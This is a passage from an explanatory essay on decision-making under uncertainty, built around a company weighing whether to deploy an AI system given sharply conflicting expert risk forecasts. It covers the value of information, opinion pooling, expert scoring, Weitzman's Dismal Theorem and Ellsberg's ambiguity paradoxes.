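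Real tests are sometimes wrong. The company should deploy unless the weight on the 20% forecast exceeds about 24.5%. Suppose a test raises the alarm 80% of the time if the 20% forecast is right and 10% of the time if the 0.12% forecast is right. An alarm then raises the weight on the 20% forecast to 47%, so the company should not deploy. This test is worth 0.15, half as much as the perfect one. A weaker test, with alarm rates of 60% and 30%, would raise that weight only to 18%. The test would be worth nothing, because the company would deploy with or without an alarm.

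Tests that could settle the disagreement about AI may be hard to find. In the adversarial collaboration that supplied the two forecasts, even the best question the participants found would have narrowed the gap only slightly. The 0.30 is the most the company should pay for any test of which forecast is right, and the available tests are probably worth much less.

Free information can never lower expected utility for someone who follows Savage's axioms, because the person can always ignore it. Some people who are averse to ambiguity would still refuse it.

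### When deployment cannot be undone

Often the company can get the test result only by postponing deployment. If deployment is permanent, deploying now means giving up the chance to use the result. The option value of that chance is the 0.30 already calculated for the perfect test and 0.15 for the imperfect one. The company would have no reason to wait if it could deploy now, withdraw the system after a bad result and be sure that no harm had occurred in the meantime.

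The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, described this effect in 1974. Suppose a government is considering a dam that would permanently flood a valley. If it compares the expected benefits and costs as though it would never learn anything more, it overestimates the case for building. The government can leave the valley alone this year and still build next year, but it cannot undo the flooding once it has built. Their argument does not assume that the government is averse to risk or ambiguity.

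Waiting causes losses, including the benefits that users miss in the meantime. If a year's delay loses 0.10, the company should wait for the perfect test or for the one worth 0.15, but not for the one it would ignore. If the delay loses 0.40, it should deploy at once. If its advisers agreed on 2.108%, the company would learn nothing from the test, so even a small loss would be reason enough not to wait.

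Delay can also cause irreversible losses. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, imagines that concern about safety slows AI research and a pandemic then kills everyone before an AI can develop a cure. If waiting carries such a risk, the company has to compare what it would lose by waiting with what it would lose by going ahead.

### The chance that a risk analysis is wrong

So far the expected probability has stayed at 2.108% while the spread around it varied. In many cases, doubt about an estimate changes the expected probability itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability that a decision-maker needs is

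P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

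A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. To make the chance of a flaw easier to estimate, they divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies it to the case, and calculations, all of which have to be adequate. Even the calculations are unreliable. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1–2% of doses are wrong, although lives depend on getting them right.

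Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist put the probability of a black-hole disaster there below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that small. Even a reader who accepts the physics must ask how often such arguments are wrong, and how dangerous the collider would be if this one were.

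An error in a moderate estimate could just as easily mean that the danger is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. A second argument can help. If it is fully independent, equally reliable and supports the same figure, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is still one in a thousand, the overall probability drops to about two in a billion.

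The running example fits the formula. Suppose the sceptics' reasoning has a 90% chance of being sound and implies a risk of 0.12%, while the risk is 20% if the reasoning is flawed. The overall probability is again 2.108%. A company that used 0.12% because it found the sceptics' reasoning convincing would ignore the 10% chance that the reasoning is flawed, which accounts for most of the overall probability.

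### Unknown scale and fat tails

An analysis may also use the right type of probability distribution but the wrong scale. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that it falls more than 5 units below its mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation is instead equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its average is still 1, but the chance of such a fall rises to about 1 in 4,700, nearly all of it from the larger value. Jensen's inequality explains this too, because over this range the probability of an extreme result grows faster and faster as the standard deviation increases.

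*Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (Weitzman, 2007) applies this idea to climate change. It focuses on climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide and multiplies the effect of emissions. Based on 18 studies, Weitzman assumed a 2% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 8°C. Extreme values are rare by definition, so any finite set of observations contains little information about them.

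In his simplest model, y is the logarithm of future consumption and has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and an unknown standard deviation. The decision-maker estimates the standard deviation from n observations with variance v, starting from a prior that favours no particular scale. After averaging over the possible standard deviations, the probability density of y is proportional to

[1 + (y − μ)² / (nv)]^(−(n+1)/2).

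This is Student's t-distribution, which resembles a normal distribution in the middle but has fatter tails. As y becomes very low, its density shrinks only like a power of y, whereas the density of a normal distribution shrinks faster than any exponential function.

Weitzman combined this distribution with a standard utility function in which the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. That value grows exponentially as y falls, faster than the probabilities shrink, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite for any finite number of observations. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything it has now to secure one more unit of consumption in the distant future. Weitzman called his general version the Dismal Theorem and published it in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic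 Climate Change* (2009).

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he showed that a fat tail alone does not make expected utility infinite. If the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to cᵏ, where c is consumption, and α measures aversion to risk, expected utility is finite whenever k + 2 − α is positive. For example, it is finite when α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite when α = 3.5 and k = 1. Nordhaus concluded from records of past collapses in consumption that their tail is not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

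Nordhaus also objected to the utility function. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, humanity should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 10⁻²⁰ or smaller. He thought societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive. He added that the theorem does not compare policies. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, their probability does not affect what anyone should do.

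Weitzman had anticipated part of this reply. He made the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he derived from how much people value a reduction in their own risk of death. With his rough figures, the minimum was about 1% of present consumption. But the answer was extremely sensitive to this minimum, and he doubted that anyone knew where to set it. Weitzman (2011) later said he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the particular model.

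In *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, Dethier argues that the economists Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities to count. Both accepted that nobody knows how improbable the worst climate outcomes are. Nordhaus thought this was a reason to leave those outcomes out of the calculation, while Weitzman thought it was a reason to include them.

Someone who follows Savage can reject the infinite result, because his postulate P6 rules out infinitely bad outcomes, but they must still accept the fatter tail, which follows from averaging over an unknown scale. In the running example, the fatter tail makes no difference because the catastrophe has a fixed utility of −19. If −19 stood for a range of disasters, and the company was unsure how severe they could get, it would have to check whether that figure gave enough weight to the worst of them.

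### Is AI risk low in most possible worlds?

Uncertainty made extreme outcomes more probable in Weitzman's model, but Bates, a health economist, argued that it makes AI catastrophe less probable than most experts think. Bates asked 42 people interested in existential risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps to a catastrophe, for example that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, or that nobody can contain a system that seeks power. Multiplying the group's typical answers for the six steps gave an overall risk of 18.7%.

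Bates then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were at least 50%. One low answer makes the product low, and high answers can't compensate because no probability exceeds 100%. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3% even before multiplying by the sixth answer. Bates summarised the 5,000 products as a risk of 1.6%, using the geometric mean of the odds, an average that gives less weight to a few high values.

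Ross Rheingans-Yoo replied to the Effective Altruism Forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, that a decision requires the arithmetic mean of the possible risks. He imagined a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average and one should take it. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and someone using that figure would wrongly reject the bet. For Bates's simulations, the arithmetic mean was 9.65%. Another commenter noted that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.66 percentage points to the overall probability, so it cannot be 1.6%.

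This criticism is correct. If the answers for the six steps are independent, as they are in Bates's simulation, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. When a commenter asked for the product of the arithmetic means, Bates calculated 9.74%, nearly the same as the simulation's 9.65%. Uncertainty about each step therefore doesn't change the expected probability. If the answers for different steps tend to be high or low together, the expected probability is higher than the product of the means. Bates acknowledged that the method fails when the steps are correlated.

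The low figure also depends on the model's structure, in which every step has to happen. One commenter showed that multiplying six random numbers between 10% and 90% gives about 1.5% on average, so uninformative answers could produce a similar result. A model with several separate routes to catastrophe would tend to give high figures. The geometric mean was also sensitive to extreme answers, and rose to about 7% when Bates removed them.

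These objections don't affect Bates's other claim, that most of the risk may lie in a minority of possible worlds. The running example fits this claim, with a 90% chance that the risk is 0.12%. Bates compared the situation to buying a house in an area where a bad electrician wired some of the houses. Those houses each have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and the others have a 1% chance. A buyer who knows only that the average chance is 10% might insure the house and move in, but it would be better to find out who wired it. For the same reason, Bates wanted funders to spend much more on finding out whether AI risk is high or low.

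That recommendation assumes that the simulated worlds differ in some fact that research could uncover, as the houses do, but the survey does not show this. One commenter imagined two respondents. The first gives humanity a 50% chance of survival because everything depends on a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks making AI safe is equally likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or hard, with a 1% chance. Both would write 50%, but only the second could learn more from research before 2040.

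## How should conflicting expert forecasts become one probability?

The company in the running example took a weighted average of the forecasts, with 90% of the weight on the sceptics' forecast. Someone has to choose the weights and the formula, because the forecasts don't determine them, and the choice can decide whether the company deploys. Statisticians use the term "opinion pooling" for any formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares the main formulas and concludes that the right one depends on what the result is for and whether the experts have the same information.

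### Two averages on opposite sides of the break-even point

The linear average is the weighted average behind every expected probability so far. The main alternative works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For odds o₁, o₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, the geometric mean of odds is

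o* = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × …,

and the pooled probability is o*/(1 + o*). This amounts to taking a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds, so statisticians also call it logarithmic pooling.

Suppose the company gives the forecasts of 0.12% and 20% equal weight. Their linear average is 10.1%. The corresponding odds are 0.0012 and 0.25, and their geometric mean is 0.0173, which gives a pooled probability of 1.7%. The break-even probability is 5%, so the company should withhold the system if it uses the linear average (deploying has an expected utility of −1.01) and deploy it if it uses the geometric mean of the odds (+0.66).

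The 20% forecast needs about 24.5% of the weight to rule out deployment under the linear average, and about 71% under the geometric mean of odds. A very low forecast greatly reduces the geometric mean because the formula depends on ratios between odds, so moving from 0.12% to 1.2% has the same effect as moving from 1.2% to 10.7%. If the sceptics said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the linear average would fall by only 0.06 percentage points, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%. A single forecast of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are, so Dietrich and List allow only forecasts above zero.

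### What each formula preserves

A panel might separately estimate the probability of each way a catastrophe could happen. Suppose people could misuse the system or lose control of it, but not both, and the advisers give the following probabilities.

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.11% | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Concerned adviser | 1% | 19% | 20% |
| Linear average | 0.56% | 9.51% | 10.1% |
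| Geometric pool, routes estimated separately | 0.33% | 0.48% | 0.81% |
| Geometric pool, catastrophe as a single event | – | – | 1.7% |

The linear average is the same whether the company pools the total or pools the parts and adds the results. Statisticians say it respects marginal probabilities. The geometric result halves when the panel splits the catastrophe in two, even though nobody has changed their mind. Whoever writes the list of questions could therefore influence the pooled probability.

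Dietrich and List report a theorem about two conditions for pooling forecasts. The pooled probability of an event may depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and if the experts all agree, the pooled probabilities must match theirs. If there are more than two possible states of the world, only linear averages meet both conditions. The theorem also implies that an expert's weight must be the same for every event. A company might want to trust security specialists more about misuse and machine-learning researchers more about loss of control, but if it varies the weights, the probabilities it assigns to all the possible states may no longer sum to one.

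The geometric mean has a different advantage. When advisers agree on the strength of new evidence, it gives the same result whether the company pools their forecasts before or after they update. Suppose an incident occurs that both advisers consider five times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each multiplies their odds by five, so the sceptic moves to 0.6% and the concerned adviser to 55.6%. The linear average of these new forecasts is 28.1%, but averaging the original forecasts and then multiplying the odds by five gives 35.9%. The geometric mean gives 8.0% in either order. Dietrich and List warn that when the order matters, someone can manipulate the result by choosing when to disclose information.

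They conclude that linear averages can be defended as a fair representation of a panel's views but not as a way of finding the truth, but that conclusion concerns fixed weights. In the running example, a weight is the company's degree of belief that a forecast is the right one, so it should change with the evidence. The concerned adviser thought the incident more probable beforehand than the sceptic did, so that adviser's weight should rise from 50% to 64%. With the new weights, the linear average of the new forecasts is 35.9%, the same as if the company had pooled the forecasts before updating on the incident.

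Another complaint is that linear averages can link events that every expert considers unrelated, but a similar reply applies. In the earlier example, the average linked the failures of the two safeguards, and this link was appropriate because the failure of one was evidence about which forecast to believe.

With fixed weights, no formula has both advantages unless it adopts a single expert's forecasts. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that some statisticians, including Dennis Lindley, consider this unimportant, because a pooled probability is nobody's belief and need not behave like one. That may satisfy someone summarising a panel for a report, but it does not help a company that intends to act on the figure, because Savage's theory requires the company's own probabilities to be consistent.

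The choice between the linear average and the geometric mean of odds depends on what the forecasts represent. If exactly one forecast is right and each is weighted by its credibility, the linear average follows from the rules of probability, as Rheingans-Yoo argued against Bates. But the forecasts may all be imperfect readings of the same evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that if the experts began with the same probability, the geometric mean of odds gives the forecast of an imaginary expert whose evidence was as strong as the average of theirs. On that view, a forecast of 20% can be an overreaction that the lower forecast helps to correct.

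Accuracy on past questions gives some support to the geometric mean. *Aggregating forecasts*, an online forum discussion, cites work by Ville Satopää and colleagues in which the geometric mean outperformed several other formulas, but the discussion finds the theoretical case unsettled. A good average score on ordinary questions is weak evidence for a rare catastrophe, because the formulas differ most when one forecast is close to zero.

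### Treating forecasts as evidence

If every expert says 10%, both averages give 10%, however the experts reached that figure. Suppose the company and two experts all start at 1%, and each expert then does some research and arrives at 10%. The odds at 10% are 11 times the odds at 1%, so each expert has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 11. The company should multiply its own odds by 11 twice if the experts found different evidence, which brings it to 55%, but only once if they read the same report, which brings it to 10%.

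Dietrich and List likewise argue that if every expert on a climate panel gives an event a probability of 90%, each having started from a much lower figure and raised it because of private evidence, the group's probability should be higher than 90%. They recommend multiplying probabilities rather than averaging them when the experts' information does not overlap, and taking a geometric average when it is identical.

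When forecasts conflict, multiplying the evidence from each side makes the result depend heavily on the starting probability. If everyone began at 1%, the sceptics' evidence divided the odds by about 8 and the concerned group's multiplied them by about 25, so the combined probability is 2.9%. If everyone began at 0.1%, the sceptics' evidence barely changed the odds and the concerned group's raised them greatly, so the combined probability is 23%. Multiplying would also count much of the evidence twice, because the participants in the adversarial collaboration had argued with one another for eight weeks and much of their evidence was common to both sides.

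A fully Bayesian approach can deal with any mixture of shared and private evidence. It treats the forecasts as data, like the readings of several instruments:

P(catastrophe | forecasts) ∝ P(catastrophe) × P(forecasts | catastrophe).

The last factor is the probability that these experts would give these forecasts if a catastrophe were coming. The company also needs the probability that they would give the same forecasts if none were coming. The ratio of the two determines how much the forecasts should change its estimate of the risk. If one expert always repeats another's forecast, adding the repeated forecast does not change the ratio.

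Even partial copying among experts reduces how much each additional forecast adds. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten experts reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones would, and averaging a thousand only as much as averaging just under two. The 1,580 answers to the latest AI Impacts survey therefore provide less evidence than 1,580 independent answers would.

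*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls the Bayesian approach natural but difficult to apply, because the calculation has to include every dependence between the experts' opinions. For AI catastrophe, the company would also have to guess both of the probabilities it needs, because nobody can observe what sceptics tend to say in worlds where the catastrophe happens.

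Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specialises in expert judgment, thinks the Bayesian approach to combining expert forecasts has failed. In *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, Cooke (2014) imagines a decision-maker who has their own estimates of two quantities and consults an expert about both. The decision-maker considers the expert equally prone to error on both, and wants to use the expert's error on the first to judge their estimate of the second. If the expert's median for the first quantity is at the 70th percentile of the decision-maker's own distribution, the expert's median for the second must also be at the 70th percentile of the decision-maker's distribution for that quantity, so the decision-maker could work out the expert's second answer without asking. A Bayesian can reply that the decision-maker should have revised both distributions on hearing from the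 expert, which removes the contradiction. However, few real decision-makers could specify in advance how every possible answer would change their minds.

### Scoring the experts

Cooke prefers to measure how good the experts are by testing them, as people test an instrument on known quantities before relying on it for unknown ones. An analyst prepares questions from the experts' own field and has, or will soon have, the answers. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, intended as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If these are accurate, about 5% of the true answers will be below the low figure, 45% between the low and the middle, 45% between the middle and the high, and 5% above the high.

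The analyst then calculates the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the expert's if the percentiles were accurate. The higher this probability, the more weight the expert gets. Narrow ranges also earn some credit, though less, so an expert cannot do well just by giving enormous ranges. Cooke designed the scoring so that, in the long run, experts can expect their best scores only if they state what they really believe.

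Experts can differ greatly in accuracy. In one study of information security, 13 experts answered ten test questions. The best expert's ranges contained nine of the ten true answers, and the worst expert's contained one. Their accuracy scores were 0.314 and 0.00000005.

Performance weights also seem to work on questions that the analyst did not use to set them. A review of 62 studies set the weights with some of the test questions and scored the results on the rest, and performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of the studies. Earlier checks were less favourable, including one on 40 studies that found no significant difference, but Cooke argues that those checks used a procedure biased against his method. Weights based on reputation, measured by how often other scientists cited an expert, did about as well as equal weights and worse than performance weights.

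The choice of weights can have large practical effects. In 2012, twelve experts estimated how much melting of Greenland's ice sheet would raise sea level by 2100. Their 95th percentiles ranged from 15 cm to 120 cm. The pooled 95th percentile was about 80 cm with equal weights and close to 30 cm with performance weights, a difference that would greatly change the design of a sea wall built for the 1-in-20 case.

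Even performance weights depend partly on value judgments. Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, cautiously recommends linear averages to policymakers, but argues that any pooling method involves hidden value judgments in the rule used to score the experts. For example, a rule that penalises experts more for missing a danger than for raising a false alarm would give more weight to pessimists. A company that calculates its weights from data still decides which errors matter most when it chooses the scoring rule.

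Cooke's method assumes that experts can put numbers on their uncertainty. Some climate economists deny this and call the uncertainty deep or Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. Cooke replies that "we don't know the probability" makes sense only if a probability is a property of the world that people have failed to discover. If it is a degree of belief, he argues, experts can find theirs by introspection. He adds that Knight himself was willing to call risk objective probability and uncertainty subjective probability.

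Cooke also thinks that refusing to use numbers leads to worse reasoning. A 2010 report by the US National Research Council expressed high or very high confidence in each of six statements about climate change, where high confidence meant at least an 80% chance of being true. If each statement has an 80% chance, the chance that all six are true could be anything from 0 to 80%, so a reader cannot tell how confident to be in all six together. Cooke calls other uncertainty shallow because it comes from undefined terms. Some of the disagreement about AI "disempowerment" is probably of this kind, and a better definition would remove it.

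This defence is convincing as an argument that an individual expert who can compare bets can arrive at a probability. It does not establish whose probability a company should adopt. To decide that, Cooke relies on test questions that resemble the question of interest. Ice-sheet specialists can be given such questions about ice, but it is much less clear what would count as a test for forecasters of human extinction.

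### Do good short-term forecasters know more about catastrophe?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly an attempt to answer this question. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then, on topics including AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individually they did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned improbable events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still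 did not beat extrapolating current trends.

On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters missed by more. Across four benchmarks, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. These results give only limited support for putting more weight on the experts' higher estimates of catastrophe, because the same improvements in language models produced all four. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

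The correlations between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their concern about existential risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the company weighted forecasts by these accuracy scores, it would have no reason to expect the combined forecast to move toward either 0.12% or 20%.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the people in the same tournament who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. This pattern could count against their forecasts. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. However, someone who sincerely expects danger only from far more advanced AI would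 also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later.

Evidence about long-range forecasting in general is scarce. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review in which 38–39% of technology forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking further. So a good short-run record may be weak evidence of accuracy decades ahead, even for ordinary technologies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, to learn which kinds of forecaster do best, but treats applying those findings to long-range questions as an unsolved problem. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. Until then, a company that weights its advisers by track record has to assume that skill at short-range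 forecasting carries over to long-range questions.

### Should experts change their own minds?

A forecaster who disagrees with someone well informed has to decide how far to move toward the other person's forecast. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. They saw the same bill and are equally good at arithmetic, so philosophers call them epistemic peers. Christensen thought each friend should now consider the two answers equally likely to be right. Neither can dismiss the other's answer by pointing to their own calculation, because that calculation is what they disagree about. Adam Elga defended a general rule called the equal-weight view. Under this view, learning that a peer disagrees gives you no reason to think you are the one who is right.

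Elkin and Pettigrew set out the objections in *Opinion Pooling*. Thomas Kelly first argued that the two opinions cancel out as evidence, leaving only the original evidence, so whoever reasoned correctly from it should not change their opinion. He later accepted that a peer's disagreement can be a good reason to suspect a mistake, but held that how strong a reason it is depends on everything else one knows. Jennifer Lackey imagined a colleague who suddenly denies that 2 + 2 = 4. The sensible response is to keep one's belief and suspect that something is wrong with the colleague.

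In the adversarial collaboration, neither side moved its forecast close to the midpoint between them. Each could say that its opponents were not its peers because they reasoned badly about such questions. Under Christensen's principle, that complaint does not count, because the right way to reason is part of the dispute. A sceptic would need a separate reason to think the other side less reliable, and the tournament's short-run scores do not provide one. This suggests that most participants should have moved further, unless Kelly is right that the original evidence can outweigh an opponent's opinion.

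Even two forecasters who accepted the equal-weight view would not know which probability to adopt. Equal weights give 10.1% with one average and 1.7% with the other, and Elkin and Pettigrew leave open whether the view favours a particular formula.

The company is in a weaker position than either forecaster. It is what Roussos calls a novice, someone who cannot use their own opinion on the subject to decide which expert is right. The philosopher Martin Peterson proposed an "ecumenical principle" for such cases in 2007. It requires anyone taking precautions to consider all expert views, including those of less prominent experts. In Peterson's version, a decision-maker must believe what every expert believes, may believe what at least some of them believe, and must not believe what none of them believes. He rejected averages because they look more precise than the evidence allows. If one doctor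 thinks a treatment has a 30% chance of working and another thinks 90%, the average of 60% hides their disagreement, and neither doctor accepts that figure.

Peterson's rules do not settle the company's choice, because they let it agree either with the experts who believe deployment is safe enough or with those who believe it is not. A more recent version of the principle replaces these all-or-nothing beliefs with the full set of the experts' probabilities, here 0.12% and 20%, and applies a decision rule that can handle several probabilities at once. This avoids false precision, but who counts as an expert matters more, because a set must either include an eccentric adviser's figure or leave it out, whereas an average can give it a weight of 1%.

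### When advisers also disagree about values

Board members usually disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose two directors both value a safe deployment at +1 and not deploying at 0. The first accepts the 0.12% forecast and values the catastrophe at −99, so deploying has an expected utility of 0.88. The second accepts the 20% forecast but values the catastrophe at −3, so deploying has an expected utility of 0.2. Both vote to deploy. If they instead average their probabilities, to 10.06%, and their utilities for the catastrophe, to −51, deploying has an expected utility of −4.23.

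The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because the directors want the same act for conflicting reasons. One thinks a catastrophe would be terrible but almost certainly won't happen, while the other thinks it could easily happen but wouldn't be so bad. If the first director accepted the second's forecast, they would no longer agree about deploying. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave the example of two men who agree to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. The men can't both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason for anyone else to approve of the duel.

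Mongin proved in 1995 that if the members of a group all satisfy Savage's postulates, and their beliefs and values are varied enough, the group can meet two conditions together only by adopting the preferences of a single member. The first is that the group also satisfies the postulates, and the second is that it prefers one act to another whenever all its members do.

In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed a weaker requirement, under which the group must follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. They proved that the group's probability must then be a linear average of its members' probabilities, and its utility a weighted sum of their utilities. Dietrich mentions a related result by Mongin about beliefs alone. If a group must consider one event at least as probable as another whenever all its members do, then, given some technical assumptions,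 its probability must also be a linear average of theirs.

These results support the linear average without assuming that any one expert is right. However, a group that uses it will sometimes reject an act that all its members want. The two directors may reasonably resent this, since each is confident in their own forecast. A board can at least check for this situation by asking its members for their probabilities and their values separately before it votes. It can also weight the two differently, since a forecaster with an excellent record might deserve most of the weight on how likely a catastrophe is but no more than anyone else on how bad it would be.

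## What did Ellsberg object to in Savage's theory, and how was he answered?

All the pooling formulas produce a single probability. Savage's theory then requires the company to use that number like any other probability, however much the forecasters disagreed. Ellsberg, an economist and military analyst, thought that reasonable people often refuse to do this. He accepted subjective probability and admired Savage's work, so he challenged the theory on its own terms. Since Savage had offered his postulates as maxims that people would accept on reflection, Ellsberg looked for choices that violate them but that thoughtful people still want to make after learning of the violation. His *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two problems that lead to such choices.

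### Two urns

A person faces two urns. The unknown urn contains 100 balls, each red or black, and the person knows nothing about the proportion. The known urn contains 50 of each colour. The person can choose among four bets on a ball drawn at random.

| Bet | If the ball is red | If the ball is black |
|---|---|---|
| Red from the unknown urn | $100 | $0 |
| Black from the unknown urn | $0 | $100 |
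| Red from the known urn | $100 | $0 |
| Black from the known urn | $0 | $100 |

Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, whichever urn they draw from. But when Ellsberg asked whether they would rather bet on red from the known urn or the unknown one, most preferred the known urn, and they preferred it for black too. A small minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours.

No probabilities fit the majority's choices. Let k be the probability of red from the known urn and u the probability of red from the unknown one. A person who maximises expected utility, and likes $100 more than nothing, prefers the known urn for red only if k is greater than u. The same person prefers it for black only if 1 − k is greater than 1 − u, that is, if k is less than u. These conditions can't both be true. The same proof works in reverse for the minority, and it doesn't depend on how much anyone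 values $100.

Ellsberg traced the conflict to two of Savage's postulates: P1, which requires a consistent ordering of acts, and P2, the sure-thing principle. He imagined marking each ball "known" or "unknown" and tipping all 200 into one urn. Suppose a person is indifferent between the two colours with the same mark. The person is also indifferent between betting on all the known balls and betting on all the unknown ones, since there are 100 of each. If this person prefers a bet on known red to a bet on unknown red, the postulates lead to a contradiction:

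1. Neither bet pays if the ball is known black. By P2, the preference must survive if both bets also pay $100 in that case. The person must therefore prefer "known red or known black" to "unknown red or known black".
2. The first of these covers all the known balls, so the person values it the same as "unknown red or unknown black". By P1, the person must prefer "unknown red or unknown black" to "unknown red or known black".
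3. Both of these bets pay if the ball is unknown red. By P2, the preference must survive if neither pays in that case, so the person must prefer unknown black to known black.
4. The person is indifferent between colours with the same mark, so by P1 they must prefer unknown red to known red. That is the opposite of the preference they started with.

When people first drew a sample of two balls from the unknown urn and got one red and one black, they became slightly less reluctant to bet on that urn but still preferred the known one. Many still preferred to bet on red from the known urn when it held 49 red balls and 51 black ones, so they were not just using it to break a tie between equally good bets.

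### Three colours

The second problem tests the sure-thing principle directly. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The person chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
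| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people very often preferred I to II and IV to III. If they were maximising expected utility, the first preference would mean that they thought red more probable than black, and the second that they thought "black or yellow" more probable than "red or yellow". Subtracting the probability of yellow from both sides of the second comparison makes black more probable than red, which contradicts the first preference.

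The choices violate P2 because the two pairs of bets differ only in the yellow column, where I and II both pay nothing and III and IV both pay $100. On the other colors, III pays the same as I, and IV pays the same as II. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers I to II to prefer III to IV.

People who reverse their preference do so because the yellow prize changes what they know about their chances. A bet on red wins with exactly 30 of the 90 balls, and a bet on black wins with anywhere from 0 to 60. Adding a prize for yellow makes the red bet win with anywhere from 30 to 90 balls and the black bet win with exactly 60. P2 requires people to ignore the yellow column because it is the same for both bets, but that column determines which bet has known odds.

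Ellsberg put his problems to some of the leading decision theorists of the time. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson followed Savage's axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully. The statistician Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate them but felt guilty about it. Others, including Ellsberg, thought the conflict over and kept the choices that violated the axioms. The questions were hypothetical, and Ellsberg did not report how many people gave each answer. The answers are evidence that some well-informed people persist in violating the axioms, and later experiments measured how common such violations are.

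### What Ellsberg meant by ambiguity

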